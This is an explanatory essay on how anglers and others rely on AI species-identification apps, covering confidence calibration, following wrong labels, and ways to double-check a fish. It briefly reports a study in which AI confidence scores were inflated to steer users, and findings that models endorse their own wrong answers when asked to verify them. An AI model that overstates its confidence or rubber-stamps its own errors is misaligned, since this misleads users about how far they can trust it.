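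Those five answers had a lasting effect. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the five answers, the second group earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the first earned 5.2. Right answers with very low scores also reduced trust, but by less. When the wrong answers with high scores were all about mathematics or all about trivia, people trusted the AI less on both subjects, so an app that gives high scores to wrong snapper identifications might lose an angler's trust on flatfish too. All this happened within a few minutes, with feedback after every question. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. An angler who never learned that the labels were wrong would also have no reason to lose trust.

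### Whether correcting the score changes what people do

If users can't correct a score themselves, developers could calibrate it. Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating a model's rain and loan forecasts made no significant difference to people's trust or to how closely their decisions followed the forecasts. This seems to conflict with the city-photograph experiment, where calibrated scores led to better answers.

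The two experiments measured different things. Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the forecasts and people's decisions, such as how likely they were to cancel an outing. A correlation measures whether decisions rise and fall with the forecasts, and it stays the same if every forecast is ten points too high. People could have cancelled fewer unnecessary outings without changing the correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence against calibration for an angler, whose decision depends on whether the score is above a threshold.

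Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues made the calibrated probabilities more extreme to offset how people perceive them. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. With the setting the researchers used, the theory's formula implies that people treat a stated 90% as about 79%.

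This is risky when people compare a score with a threshold. According to the same formula, a score has to be shown as about 99% for people to treat it as 95%. An angler who would lose $5,000 for keeping a protected fish has a threshold of 99%, and would keep a fish labelled 99% when the true chance that it was legal was only 95%. The correlation also didn't measure whether people who followed a forecast more closely made better decisions.

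### Confidence that passes to the user

An AI's confidence score can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the city-photograph study, asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year and to say how sure they were. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence score averaged 80.4%. Participants' own answers were right about 64% of the time.

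While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. Some of this shift remained in the last 40 cases, which they completed without the AI. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, had an equal say or made the decisions itself while the participant watched. Many participants became more confident, but their accuracy didn't change. At the start, the more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but this link had disappeared by the second stage.

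About three-quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its score made their calibration worse. The same shift improved calibration for the few who were more overconfident than the AI. Feedback after each case weakened the effect, and people who received it showed no reliable shift after the AI was removed. No group did all 120 cases without an AI, so practice may account for some of the increase in confidence.

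This borrowed confidence could persist when the app isn't available. Queensland's identifier needs an internet connection, so someone who has seen a season of high scores near the ramp may feel equally sure when identifying snapper without it on an offshore reef. The confidence could also make an angler less willing to accept a correction from the app. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who were more confident before seeing an AI's answer were less likely to adopt it when it conflicted with their own. In an exploratory analysis, each extra point on the confidence scale was correlated with 42% lower odds of switching. Confident people are sometimes right to keep their answer, but an angler who has become too sure about mangrove jack because of an app's high scores may be more likely to dismiss a correct "red bass" label.

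### When an overstated score helps

Some evidence also supports overstating confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, started from the observation that people often ignore good advice. Their participants answered two-option questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker, which they did only about half the time. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

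The researchers trained a model on this behaviour to predict how people would respond to different scores, then used it to work out how to increase the scores so that people's final answers would be as good as possible. Accuracy improved when new participants saw the inflated scores. Among 100 people in Britain, it was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original scores.

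Inflated scores helped here because the advice was much more accurate than people working alone. It was right about 90% of the time on paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and about 87% of the time on cities, compared with 71%. In Li and colleagues' city task, the AI was only five percentage points more accurate than people alone, and inflated scores did harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues also gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people's trust changed over time. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that users who discovered confident mistakes would come to trust the advice less.

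For an angler, the larger problem is that accuracy gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose an angler trusts inflated scores and keeps 20 fish that they would otherwise have released, and 18 of them are legal. The angler's accuracy on these fish rises from 10% to 90%. But keeping the 18 legal fish saves $900 and keeping the two protected fish costs $2,000, so the angler ends up $1,100 worse off.

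Vodrahalli and colleagues note that developers could choose a different adjustment where one kind of mistake is very serious. They also acknowledge that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use yet. In a fishing app, a single adjustment wouldn't suit every user, because some have more to lose from a mistake than others. A charter captain who could lose a licence, for example, needs a higher threshold than a visitor who faces a small fine. With a calibrated score, each can apply their own threshold.

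## How often people follow wrong species labels

A confidence threshold keeps an angler from acting on low-scoring labels, but some wrong labels have high scores. The angler can avoid following those only by noticing that the label doesn't match the fish. This requires knowing the species without help and sticking to that knowledge when the app gives a different label.

### How well anglers identify fish on their own

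On trout rivers in Montana and Idaho, the native bull trout is strictly protected, but anglers may keep several of its relatives. Schmetterling and Long (1999), in *Montana anglers' inability to identify bull trout and other salmonids*, tested whether 681 anglers there could identify six species of trout and related fish. Only 44% recognised a bull trout, while 76% correctly identified a westslope cutthroat trout, which also has harvest restrictions. Across all six species, the anglers were right 63% of the time, and they often confused related fish. Local and more experienced anglers did better than visitors and beginners.

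In Idaho, Lamansky, Schill and Mamer (2001), in *Human Dimension Studies*, report interviews with 1,308 anglers on four rivers. The interviewers took each person aside, out of earshot of any companions, and showed them five mounted trout one at a time. The results varied a good deal from river to river:

| Mounted fish | Correct on the worst river | Correct on the best river |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout | 77.3% | 95.5% |
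| Cutthroat trout | 51.1% | 89.1% |
| Brown trout | 37.5% | 76.9% |
| Brook trout | 40.4% | 53.1% |
| Bull trout | 17.3% | 25.6% |

Bull trout don't live in the stretches of river where these interviews took place, so the anglers had little reason to know them. In an earlier survey on two Idaho rivers where the state had banned keeping bull trout, 30% to 45% of anglers could identify one. The low figures are still relevant to someone fishing away from home, who may not know that a protected look-alike exists.

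Other groups did much better. Lamansky and colleagues cite an Alberta survey in which 77% to 83% of anglers identified bull trout from pictures, and a Texas survey in which 93 of 95 saltwater anglers correctly named the fish they had kept. It isn't clear that all the Texas anglers named the exact species, and people probably know the fish they choose to keep better than a mounted fish shown to them by a stranger.

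In 2002, Montana restricted the harvest of brook trout in the main Blackfoot River so that anglers would not take bull trout by mistake, according to Montana Fish, Wildlife & Parks (2022).

Expertise can greatly improve bird identification. In *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues asked 2,697 people to name the birds in 24 pictures, four for each of six common British species, without a list of answers to choose from. Self-rated novices got 35% right, and self-rated experts got 95%.

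Experts also sometimes mistook common birds for rare ones, which novices seldom did. Although the quiz title said the birds were common British ones, 113 people named at least one rarity or a species never recorded wild in Britain. These people rated their own expertise higher than the others did, and more of them had used a field guide or website. People who know more species have more wrong names to choose from. In fishing, this kind of mistake usually does less harm, since an angler who mistakes a common fish for a rare protected one will release it. It would do more harm if an expert rejected a correct "red bass" label and decided the fish was an unusual species that was legal to keep.

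### Two sparrows and a wrong label

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 342 people in the UK to sort photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows. The task is close to telling a mangrove jack from a red bass. Participants studied three example photographs of each species and then judged ten birds, without learning which answers were right. The AI identified eight of the ten correctly and got one of each species wrong. It showed no confidence score, so the experiment measures the influence of the label and any features listed with it.

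The AI first checked the photograph for six features, then weighed the results to choose a species. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides counted towards Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest counted towards Savannah sparrow.

One group had no AI. A second saw only the AI's label. A third also saw six boxes, one for each feature, which were blue if the AI had detected the feature and grey if it had not. The fourth group could click on a box to correct it, and the AI then recalculated its label.

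| Support | Correct on all ten photographs | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and listed features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable features | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are worked out from the other two columns, and rounding could put each of them off by about five points.

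Counting how often people agree with a wrong label overstates its influence, because some would make the same mistake without it. Participants had only two species to choose from, so anyone who misidentified a bird that the AI had also got wrong gave the same answer as the AI. About 45% of people who saw only the label did so, but about 31% of people without an AI made the same mistake. The label itself may therefore have misled only about 14 in every 100 people. The same subtraction gives about 19 in 100 when the label came with listed features and about nine in 100 when people could edit those features.

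Even these differences are uncertain. Each person saw only two wrong labels, and none of the drops in the last column was statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons. But there was strong evidence that the AI's effect depended on whether it was right.

The group without an AI may also have been unusually careful. The researchers excluded 196 people who failed attention checks, and 130 of them came from that group. If the people who remained were more attentive than those in the other groups, the comparison exaggerates the harm done by a wrong label.

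People who could edit the features changed 33% of those the AI had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But 30 of the 86 people in this group never changed anything. Leaving them out raises the group's accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 60% to 65%. This may be partly because careful people were more likely to edit the features. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaving out people who made no changes in a companion experiment on fraudulent emails made little difference.

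The effect of listing the features is less clear. In the sparrow experiment, people who saw the list seem to have been slightly worse at catching the AI's mistakes than people who saw only the label, though the gap could easily be chance. In the email experiment, the list raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 55% to 68%. This may be because most people have read enough emails to judge whether a listed feature, such as a claim of urgency, is really there, while someone looking at an unfamiliar sparrow may take the list as further evidence for the label.

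The participants had also read a warning that blindly trusting the system could lead to errors. They still followed many of the wrong labels, but the experiment can't show whether the warning helped because it had no group without one.

On average the label still helped, because it prevented more mistakes on the eight photographs the AI got right than it caused on the two it got wrong. An angler can't count on that balance for every species. If an app's list doesn't include red bass, any species name it gives a red bass is wrong, so only the last column of the table applies.

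### Experts who gave up the right answer

The sparrow experiment didn't record what people thought before they saw the label, so it can't show how many knew the right answer and abandoned it. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) did record this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* ("XAI" is explainable AI, which gives reasons for its answers). They recruited 136 people, many through birding and conservation groups, and used a short identification test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named the bird in 12 photographs, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again.

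The AI was right on exactly half of the photographs by design. Some participants saw written explanations, such as a description of a yellow belly and a grey head. Others saw three photographs that the AI had rated most similar.

| Group and type of explanation | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, words | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |
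| Experts, words | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |

The AI improved non-experts' accuracy far more than experts', but non-experts were still slightly less accurate than if they had copied its every answer. Experts were more accurate than the AI because they rejected some of its mistakes.

Participants also accepted many of the AI's wrong species labels. The researchers deliberately made half of the explanations wrong, meaning that they didn't fit the species the AI had named. A correct explanation fitted the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, so a participant might see the wrong species name beside three photographs of the species it named.

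When experts had first identified the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong name, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's name, but only 29% of the time if the photographs did. Explanations in words made no significant difference in these cases.

If a fishing app showed standard reference pictures beside its label, each mistake would pair a wrong label with accurate pictures of the species it named, which is the more persuasive combination. An app that mislabelled a fish as a mangrove jack, for example, would show real mangrove jacks, but the pictures would not be evidence that the angler was holding one.

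When the AI's answer was right, photographs of other species also made non-experts 26 percentage points less likely to switch to it from a wrong answer.

Non-experts kept correct first answers less often than experts, but this finding is based on very few cases. The 28 non-experts who saw explanations in words gave only about 21 correct first answers in total, including those on photographs where the AI was right.

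The explanations also varied in tone, with wording such as "definitely" or "might be", but this had no detectable effect on whether people followed the AI. The tone was unrelated to whether the AI was right, so participants had no reason to learn from it. A confidence percentage that varied with accuracy could affect people differently.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many anglers would catch a wrong label. Let h be the share who can identify the fish without help, and k the share of those people who keep their answer when the app disagrees. The share who catch the mistake is then about

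h × k

Suppose an app labelled a bull trout "brook trout". In Schmetterling and Long's survey, 44% of anglers identified bull trout correctly. If 29% to 57% of those anglers rejected the wrong label, as the expert birders who saw photographs did, 13 to 25 of every 100 anglers would overrule the app. On the Idaho river with the lowest score, where 17.3% identified bull trout correctly, five to ten of every 100 would.

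These figures combine anglers with birders, so they are only an illustration. They also leave out people who couldn't name a bull trout but might release it because they could tell that something was wrong. Still, improving k can't help anglers who don't know the fish, and they were the majority in the Montana survey.

### Bumblebees and a label people can argue with

Wrong suggestions did less harm in a British study of bumblebees, where people could respond to the AI. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, ran their test in an online training tool covering 22 species. The screen showed the AI's three most likely species above the full list. Users could select features they saw on the bee, such as the order of its stripes, and the AI would replace mismatched suggestions with the next most likely species.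 They could then submit any species, including ones the AI hadn't suggested.

The researchers compared the tool with an earlier version that had the same list of features but no AI. They used an easy set of 49 photographs, mostly of common species, and a difficult set of 35 that included rare ones.

| Photographs | Correct without the AI | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right species in the AI's first three | 65% | 69% |
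| Easy, right species missing | 35% | 41% |
| Difficult, right species in the AI's first three | 50% | 65% |
| Difficult, right species missing | 59% | 59% |

Users were no less accurate with the AI than without it, even when all three of its first suggestions were wrong. One likely reason is that users who selected the right features could remove the wrong species from the suggestions and add the right one. Users are also less committed to an answer when they see three names instead of one, and the full list remained on the screen.

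The comparison has weaknesses. The AI version replaced the older one in 2020, so Sharma and colleagues compared people who used the tool at different times rather than randomly assigned groups. The right species was missing from the first three suggestions for only 18 photographs. Users could switch the AI off, and they learned the right answer after every bee, which gave them a chance to discover the AI's weaknesses. They had also come to the site to practise identification, so they were probably more willing to study an animal's markings than an angler deciding whether to keep a fish.

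Because users and the AI could finish with different answers, the researchers also tried combining the two. They started with the odds that a bee belonged to a given species before anyone had looked at it, and adjusted those odds for each answer:

final odds = starting odds × (factor for the user's answer) × (factor for the AI's answer)

Each factor is the chance of getting that answer if the bee belongs to the species, divided by the chance of getting it if the bee does not. An answer that people often give by mistake has a factor close to one and barely changes the odds.

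The same calculation works for fish. Suppose mangrove jack outnumber red bass by five to one on a reef, and the app's "mangrove jack" label has a factor of 4.85, as in the two-reef example. The label raises the odds to about 24 to 1, or 96%, just above the 95.2% threshold. Now suppose the angler thinks the fish is a red bass. If this angler correctly identifies 80% of red bass but mistakes 10% of jacks for red bass, the angler's opinion has a factor of 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. The odds fall to about 3 to 1, or 75%, and the angler should release the fish. A reasonably skilled angler's doubt can therefore justify releasing a fish that a fairly good app labels a jack, even though the fish probably is one.

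Combining the answers in this way identified 66% of the bees correctly, more than leaving the final decision to either the users or the AI. But the formula assumes the two answers are independent, and these users had already seen the AI's suggestions. If an angler answers "mangrove jack" only because the app suggested it, multiplying by both factors counts the app's answer twice.

### Labels that people and AI make separately

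Agreement between a person and an AI is much stronger evidence that a label is right when neither has seen the other's answer. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's labels with those of visitors to a Newcastle museum, who had identified animals on public touchscreens. The visitors' most common answer was right 71% of the time, and the AI was right 78% of the time. When the two agreed, they were right 98% of the time.

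Two mediocre sources can be highly accurate when they agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 55% of the images and both wrong on about 6%. When both are wrong, they will often name different animals. If they named the same wrong animal in one in five of those cases, their shared answers would be right about 98% of the time.

Look-alike species weaken this protection. If there were only two possible species, two wrong answers would always match, and the same calculation gives about 90%. The real figure could be even lower, since the app and the angler may tend to get the same fish wrong.

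It also matters whether people see an AI suggestion before choosing a name on iNaturalist, a platform where users share and identify wildlife photographs. If two users accept the same suggested name, the record appears to have three independent opinions behind it, but both users may have relied on the AI. A high rate of agreement wouldn't show how often this happens, because people also agree with correct suggestions. To measure the suggestions' influence, researchers would have to compare identifications of the same photographs made with and without them.

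Wrong labels can also distort what biologists conclude about a species. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) estimated how widely different animals occurred in a Spanish national park, using 51,588 camera-trap images labelled by volunteers and two AI classifiers. It compared the results with estimates based on experts' labels. The AI classifiers found more of the wild boar, badgers, and rabbits and hares than the volunteers did, but their labels generally produced estimates further from the expert-based ones.

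In the team's simulations, the estimates depended most on precision, the share of a species' labels that are correct. When precision was low, the estimates were worse for animals that were easier to detect. The volunteers and the classifiers worked separately, so the study doesn't measure whether people follow AI labels. But it suggests that if anglers logged their catch under an app's wrong labels, the records could mislead a fisheries agency as well as the app's developers.

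### What could be different on a boat

None of these experiments showed an AI label to an angler, a hunter or a fisheries observer (who records the catch aboard commercial vessels). The fishing surveys measured what people knew without an app, and the reliance experiments used birds and bees. How often an angler would follow a wrong label therefore has to be inferred.

Time pressure would probably make people follow the app more. The bumblebee users sat at a screen and spent about 30 seconds on each identification. An angler with a fish out of the water has good reason to be quicker, and a hunter may have only a few seconds before the animal moves. Even without such pressure, about a third of the people who could correct the sparrow features never did.

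Higher stakes could make anglers more or less likely to follow a wrong label, probably depending on what they know. If an angler knows that a red bass has a pit in front of its eye, the risk of a large fine is a reason to check for it. An angler who doesn't know what to look for can only release the fish to be safe or rely more on the app.

Anglers' wish to keep the fish probably has a more predictable effect. If it makes them quicker to doubt "red bass" than "mangrove jack", it will increase both over-reliance on wrong "mangrove jack" labels and under-reliance on correct "red bass" labels. Both mistakes lead anglers to keep red bass. Participants in the sparrow and bumblebee studies had no such preference, since neither answer meant giving up something they wanted.

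A fisheries observer has no personal stake in keeping a fish and usually has training, which should make wrong labels easier to notice. But an observer may handle hundreds of fish in a shift, and a long run of correct labels could make checking each one seem pointless.

An experiment with anglers would need to report results separately for labels that let them keep the fish and labels that require them to release it. If wanting to keep a fish made anglers 15 percentage points more likely to accept "mangrove jack" and 15 points less likely to accept "red bass", and the app gave each label equally often, the average acceptance rate wouldn't change.

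## Deciding when to re-test and how to double-check

An angler who isn't sure about a label can photograph the fish again, try another app, look for a distinguishing feature, open an official guide or ask someone. Looking closely at the fish can add far more information than taking a second photograph in the same app. The second photograph is the easiest check, but it usually adds little because whatever caused an error the first time is probably still there.

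### How users of a bird app check its answers

The closest account of how people check a species app comes from birdwatching. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Most thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten. They trusted it in general, but many still checked individual answers before accepting them.

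Six people said they generally trusted the app more when it named a bird that was common in the area, and less when it named a rarity or a bird from a difficult group, such as small brown sparrows. Three compared their own photograph or recording with the app's reference examples, checking, for instance, whether the bill shape matched. Others tried to see a bird the app had identified only by sound, or asked more experienced birders. Four ignored answers they couldn't verify.

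The rule about rarity needs changing for fishing, where it is more useful to know how common the protected look-alike is. On a reef full of mangrove jack, the label "mangrove jack" will always seem plausible, whether or not red bass live there too.

Three people who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge the app's accuracy. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to notice a mistake. People without expertise can compare reference pictures, but it is easier for someone who knows which markings matter.

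Nineteen of the 20 users opened the app at least once a week, and people who had given up on it might have answered differently. The users also had little to lose from a wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine identifying a sick bird for a vet and competing for money on a game show. Some said they would rather use other sources, but three would choose the app on the game show if time was short. One of the three would ask other birders instead unless the answer was needed within 30 seconds, which is about as long as an angler has while holding a fish out of the water.

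Later evidence suggests that many people check less than the interviewees said they did. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* reports that reviewers for eBird, the bird sightings database, have been receiving large numbers of unexpected and sometimes questionable records from people who relied only on Merlin's sound identification. The article doesn't say what share of users do this.

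Chatbot users report similarly mixed habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a chatbot told them and 51% said they did so selectively. When people didn't check, it usually seemed to be because they lacked the knowledge, so those who most need to check may be the least able to. Researchers don't seem to have observed anglers or hunters checking a label.

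### What a second answer is worth

The earlier two-reef example shows how much a check can add. On the reef where the protected species B made up 40% of the catch, the app labelled 1,164 fish of the legal species A and 160 of B as "A". A fish with that label had an 87.9% chance of being A (odds of about 7.3 to 1), which is below the 95.2% threshold.

As in the bumblebee study, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. Here, that factor is how often A fish give the result divided by how often B fish do. Both rates must come from fish that the app has already labelled "A", because only those fish are in question. A second test is independent if it is no more likely to label a B fish "A" when the first test has made that mistake. An independent test as good as the app would label 97% of the A fish and 20% of the B fish "A". If it also labels the fish "A", the odds become 7.275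 × 0.97 / 0.20, or about 35 to 1, and the chance that the fish is legal rises to 97.2%.

A second photograph in the same app can add little evidence, because the app may repeat its mistake. If it repeats its answer for 99% of the A fish it labelled correctly and 80% of the B fish it mislabelled as A, the odds that the fish is A rise only from 7.275 to 1 to about 9 to 1 (7.275 × 0.99 / 0.80). The last row of the table is for a body feature that the angler sees in 95% of A fish and 2% of B fish. All these rates are invented for illustration.

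| Check on a fish labelled "A" | Factor | New odds | Chance of A if the check agrees | Chance of A if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second photograph, same app | 1.24 | 9 to 1 | 90.0% | 27% |
| Independent test | 4.85 | 35 to 1 | 97.2% | 21% |
| Distinguishing feature | 47.5 | 346 to 1 | 99.7% | 27% |

A second photograph in the same app could raise the probability that the label is correct above the threshold only if the app repeated its mistake on no more than about 36% of the B fish it had misidentified once. But if the app labels the second photograph "B", the fish is probably protected, and the angler should release it.

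### Why the same model repeats its mistakes

Running the same photograph through an ordinary classifier again adds no information, because it repeats the same calculation on the same pixels. Some photographs also don't show the detail needed to identify the species. If a thumb covers the pit in front of a red bass's eye, for example, no number of attempts will reveal it. *RealBirdID* (2026) collected bird pictures from iNaturalist that people could not identify to species because of the angle, an obstructed view, poor image quality or the lack of a recorded call.

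A chatbot may give a different answer on a second try, but asking it to check its own answer is a poor test. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images tended to accept their own wrong answers when asked to verify them. They favoured their own answers in general, but on average more strongly when those answers were wrong.

A new photograph can help if it shows a different part of the animal. Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, tested two plant apps on 5,291 photographs of 119 species in Alberta. They then averaged each app's scores across several views of the same plant:

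combined score = sum of the scores for a species / number of photographs

If three photographs of a fish gave red bass scores of 10%, 70% and 80%, the average would be 53%, and one misleading view would no longer decide the label. Combining views raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.5% for iNaturalist and from 79.2% to 80.9% for Flora Incognita. The comparison is not exact, because the first figure in each pair counts photographs and the second counts plants. But accuracy fell for 19 species in iNaturalist and 22 in Flora Incognita. Averaging also tended to lower the scores even as accuracy improved, so a threshold set for single photographs may not suit a combined score.

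The choice of view matters more than the number of pictures an angler adds. In *Image-Based Automated Recognition of 31 Poaceae Species*, a study of grasses, a classifier was right 62.6% of the time from the top of a leaf and 87.3% of the time from the flower head. Combining all the views gave 96.3%. For a possible red bass, a close picture of the face would probably help more than three more side views of the whole fish.

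### Second apps and second opinions

A second app is independent only if it makes different mistakes, and an angler can't easily find out whether it does. Two apps may even use the same model. eBird, for example, now flags possible misidentifications in uploaded photographs using the same technology as Merlin's photo identification, so its check isn't a real second opinion on a photograph that a birder identified with Merlin.

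Models from different developers also share mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about everyday pictures. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. On 2.5% of questions in the main test, the best model was right but a wrong answer won the vote among the models.

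Bugaud uses a standard formula to show how correlation reduces the value of extra votes:

effective number of opinions = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of models and r is the correlation between them. Two models with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, and with a correlation of 0.67, to about 1.2. Fish classifiers could be more or less correlated than these models, and the correlation for a particular pair of look-alike species could be very different from the average.

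The same problem appears with text. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement comes from having few options, as when choosing between two look-alike species. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

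The second app may also be inaccurate. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a review of tools for dealing with snakebite, tested several apps on 24 snake photographs. One app identified two correctly, called the snake non-venomous in ten and named the wrong venomous species in seven. Another returned no result for any of them. Disagreement from an app like these gives little reason to doubt a better one.

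A person can be a better second source, because people and apps tend to miss different things. The American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports that 92% of people's identifications were correct, compared with 86% of Merlin's. Merlin reported 12 species that weren't there, but it correctly identified four that the people had missed.

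An expert's opinion is most useful when the expert hasn't heard the app's answer. Someone who sends an expert a photograph with the message "the app says mangrove jack, do you agree?" is partly asking for approval of a label. It is better to send only the photograph, with the fish's face visible. The expert still can't see what the photograph leaves out, and may reply long after the fish has to be released, in which case the answer may be most useful for identifying the next fish.

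Second opinions can also make people too doubtful. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on AI-assisted decisions. When participants always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When participants could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without this side effect. An angler can tolerate some extra doubt, but one who chooses when to ask may ask only about labels they dislike and leave the others unchecked.

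### Retesting only the unwelcome answers

People examine bad news harder than good news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that green meant no deficiency waited much longer before accepting the result.

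An angler who wants to keep a fish might do the same by accepting every "A" and taking another photograph after every "B". On the reef in the example, the app first labels 36 fish of species A and 640 of species B as "B". Suppose the second test is independent and the angler keeps any fish that it labels "A". The angler then keeps about 35 more legal fish but also 128 more protected ones, which raises the number of protected fish kept from 160 to 288. Only about 21% of the fish kept because of a retest are legal.

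More attempts make this worse. With five independent tests, 67% of protected fish would get at least one "A". Repeated photographs in one app would give fewer of them an "A" because the app's answers change less often, but the bias would be in the same direction. The mistake is to let the second answer replace the first. One "A" and one "B" from equally good tests are the same evidence in either order, and here they mean the fish is probably protected.

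Checking only the fish the app labels legal also treats the two answers differently, but its errors do less harm. If the angler keeps a fish only when an independent test confirms the first "A", the number of protected fish kept falls from 160 to 32, and the angler gives up about 35 more legal fish.

An angler who seeks a further opinion only when two sources disagree won't catch cases where both are wrong but agree, such as a protected fish that two similar apps both identify as legal. Medical researchers face the same issue when they compare tests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes using a third test on 86 results where a new test and another test had conflicted. The third test agreed with the new one 64% of the time, but the researchers did not conclude from this which test was right, partly because they had used the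 third test only on the conflicts.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making only if it could change what the angler does. In the earlier example, keeping a protected fish loses $1,000 and releasing a legal one loses $50. On the reef where B is common, an angler with only an "A" label should release the fish, at an average loss of $44 per fish. A second photograph in the same app doesn't reduce this loss. Whether the new label is "A" or "B", the chance that the fish is legal stays below the threshold for keeping it, so the angler should still release it.

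The angler does better with an independent test, keeping the fish if the result is "A" and releasing it otherwise. Among the 1,324 fish labelled "A", the angler would keep 32 protected fish and release about 35 legal ones, for an average loss of $25. Looking for the distinguishing feature reduces the average loss to about $5, because the angler would keep only about three protected fish and release 58 legal ones.

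Checking a fish can save money even when its label already clears the threshold. On the reef where B is only 5% of the catch, 98.9% of "A" labels are right, and keeping all those fish costs an average of about $11 each. If the angler also looks for the feature and releases any fish without it, the average falls to about $3. A quick look costs much less than the $8 it saves, provided the angler knows what to look for and the delay doesn't harm the fish.

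The feature is so valuable in this example because the example assumes low error rates. Nobody seems to have measured how often anglers correctly see the pit on a red bass. If a beginner missed it on 30% of red bass, not seeing it would multiply the odds that the fish is legal by only about 3.2. The chance of a legal fish would then be 95.8%, barely above the threshold.

### Telling a mangrove jack from a red bass

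An official guide doesn't add evidence about a particular fish until the angler compares the two. It does tell the angler which features matter. These are the main differences according to the NSW Department of Primary Industries and the Australian Museum, with the limits set by the Queensland Government:

| | Mangrove jack (*Lutjanus argentimaculatus*) | Red bass (*Lutjanus bohar*) |
|---|---|---|
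| In front of the eye | No deep pit | Deep pit or groove, running from the nostrils to the eye |
| Scale rows on the back | Roughly parallel to the lateral line | Rise at an angle from the lateral line |
| Spiny part of the back fin | Higher | Lower |
| Colour | Reddish-brown to olive-brown | Generally darker |
| Rule in Queensland | At least 35 cm, limit of five | No take |

The lateral line is the line along the fish's side. Colour is the weakest of these features, and fin height is hard to judge without both fish to compare. The face and scale rows are better checks, and using both guards against missing a pit because of glare or haste. Because "red bass" is also a local name for the mangrove jack, anglers should search for pictures by scientific name.

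It helps to look at the fish before reading the label, because someone who has just read "mangrove jack" may see the smooth face they expect. eBird similarly describes the Merlin app's suggestions as a starting point and tells users to verify each one independently before reporting it.

### Handling time and lost signal

All of this has to happen quickly. In *Identifying thresholds in air exposure, water temperature and fish size*, Brownscombe, Ward and colleagues (2022) held 337 brook trout in Quebec out of the water for 0 to 90 seconds, then tested their reflexes. Fish held out for 60 or 90 seconds were more impaired than those held out for 30 seconds or less. Trout longer than about 33 cm lost their balance more often after 30 seconds than after ten or less, and water above 19.5°C worsened the effects of long exposure. Only 6% of the fish monitored overnight died. Reef snapper may respond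 differently, but 60 seconds is too long to keep a fish in the air for an app check.

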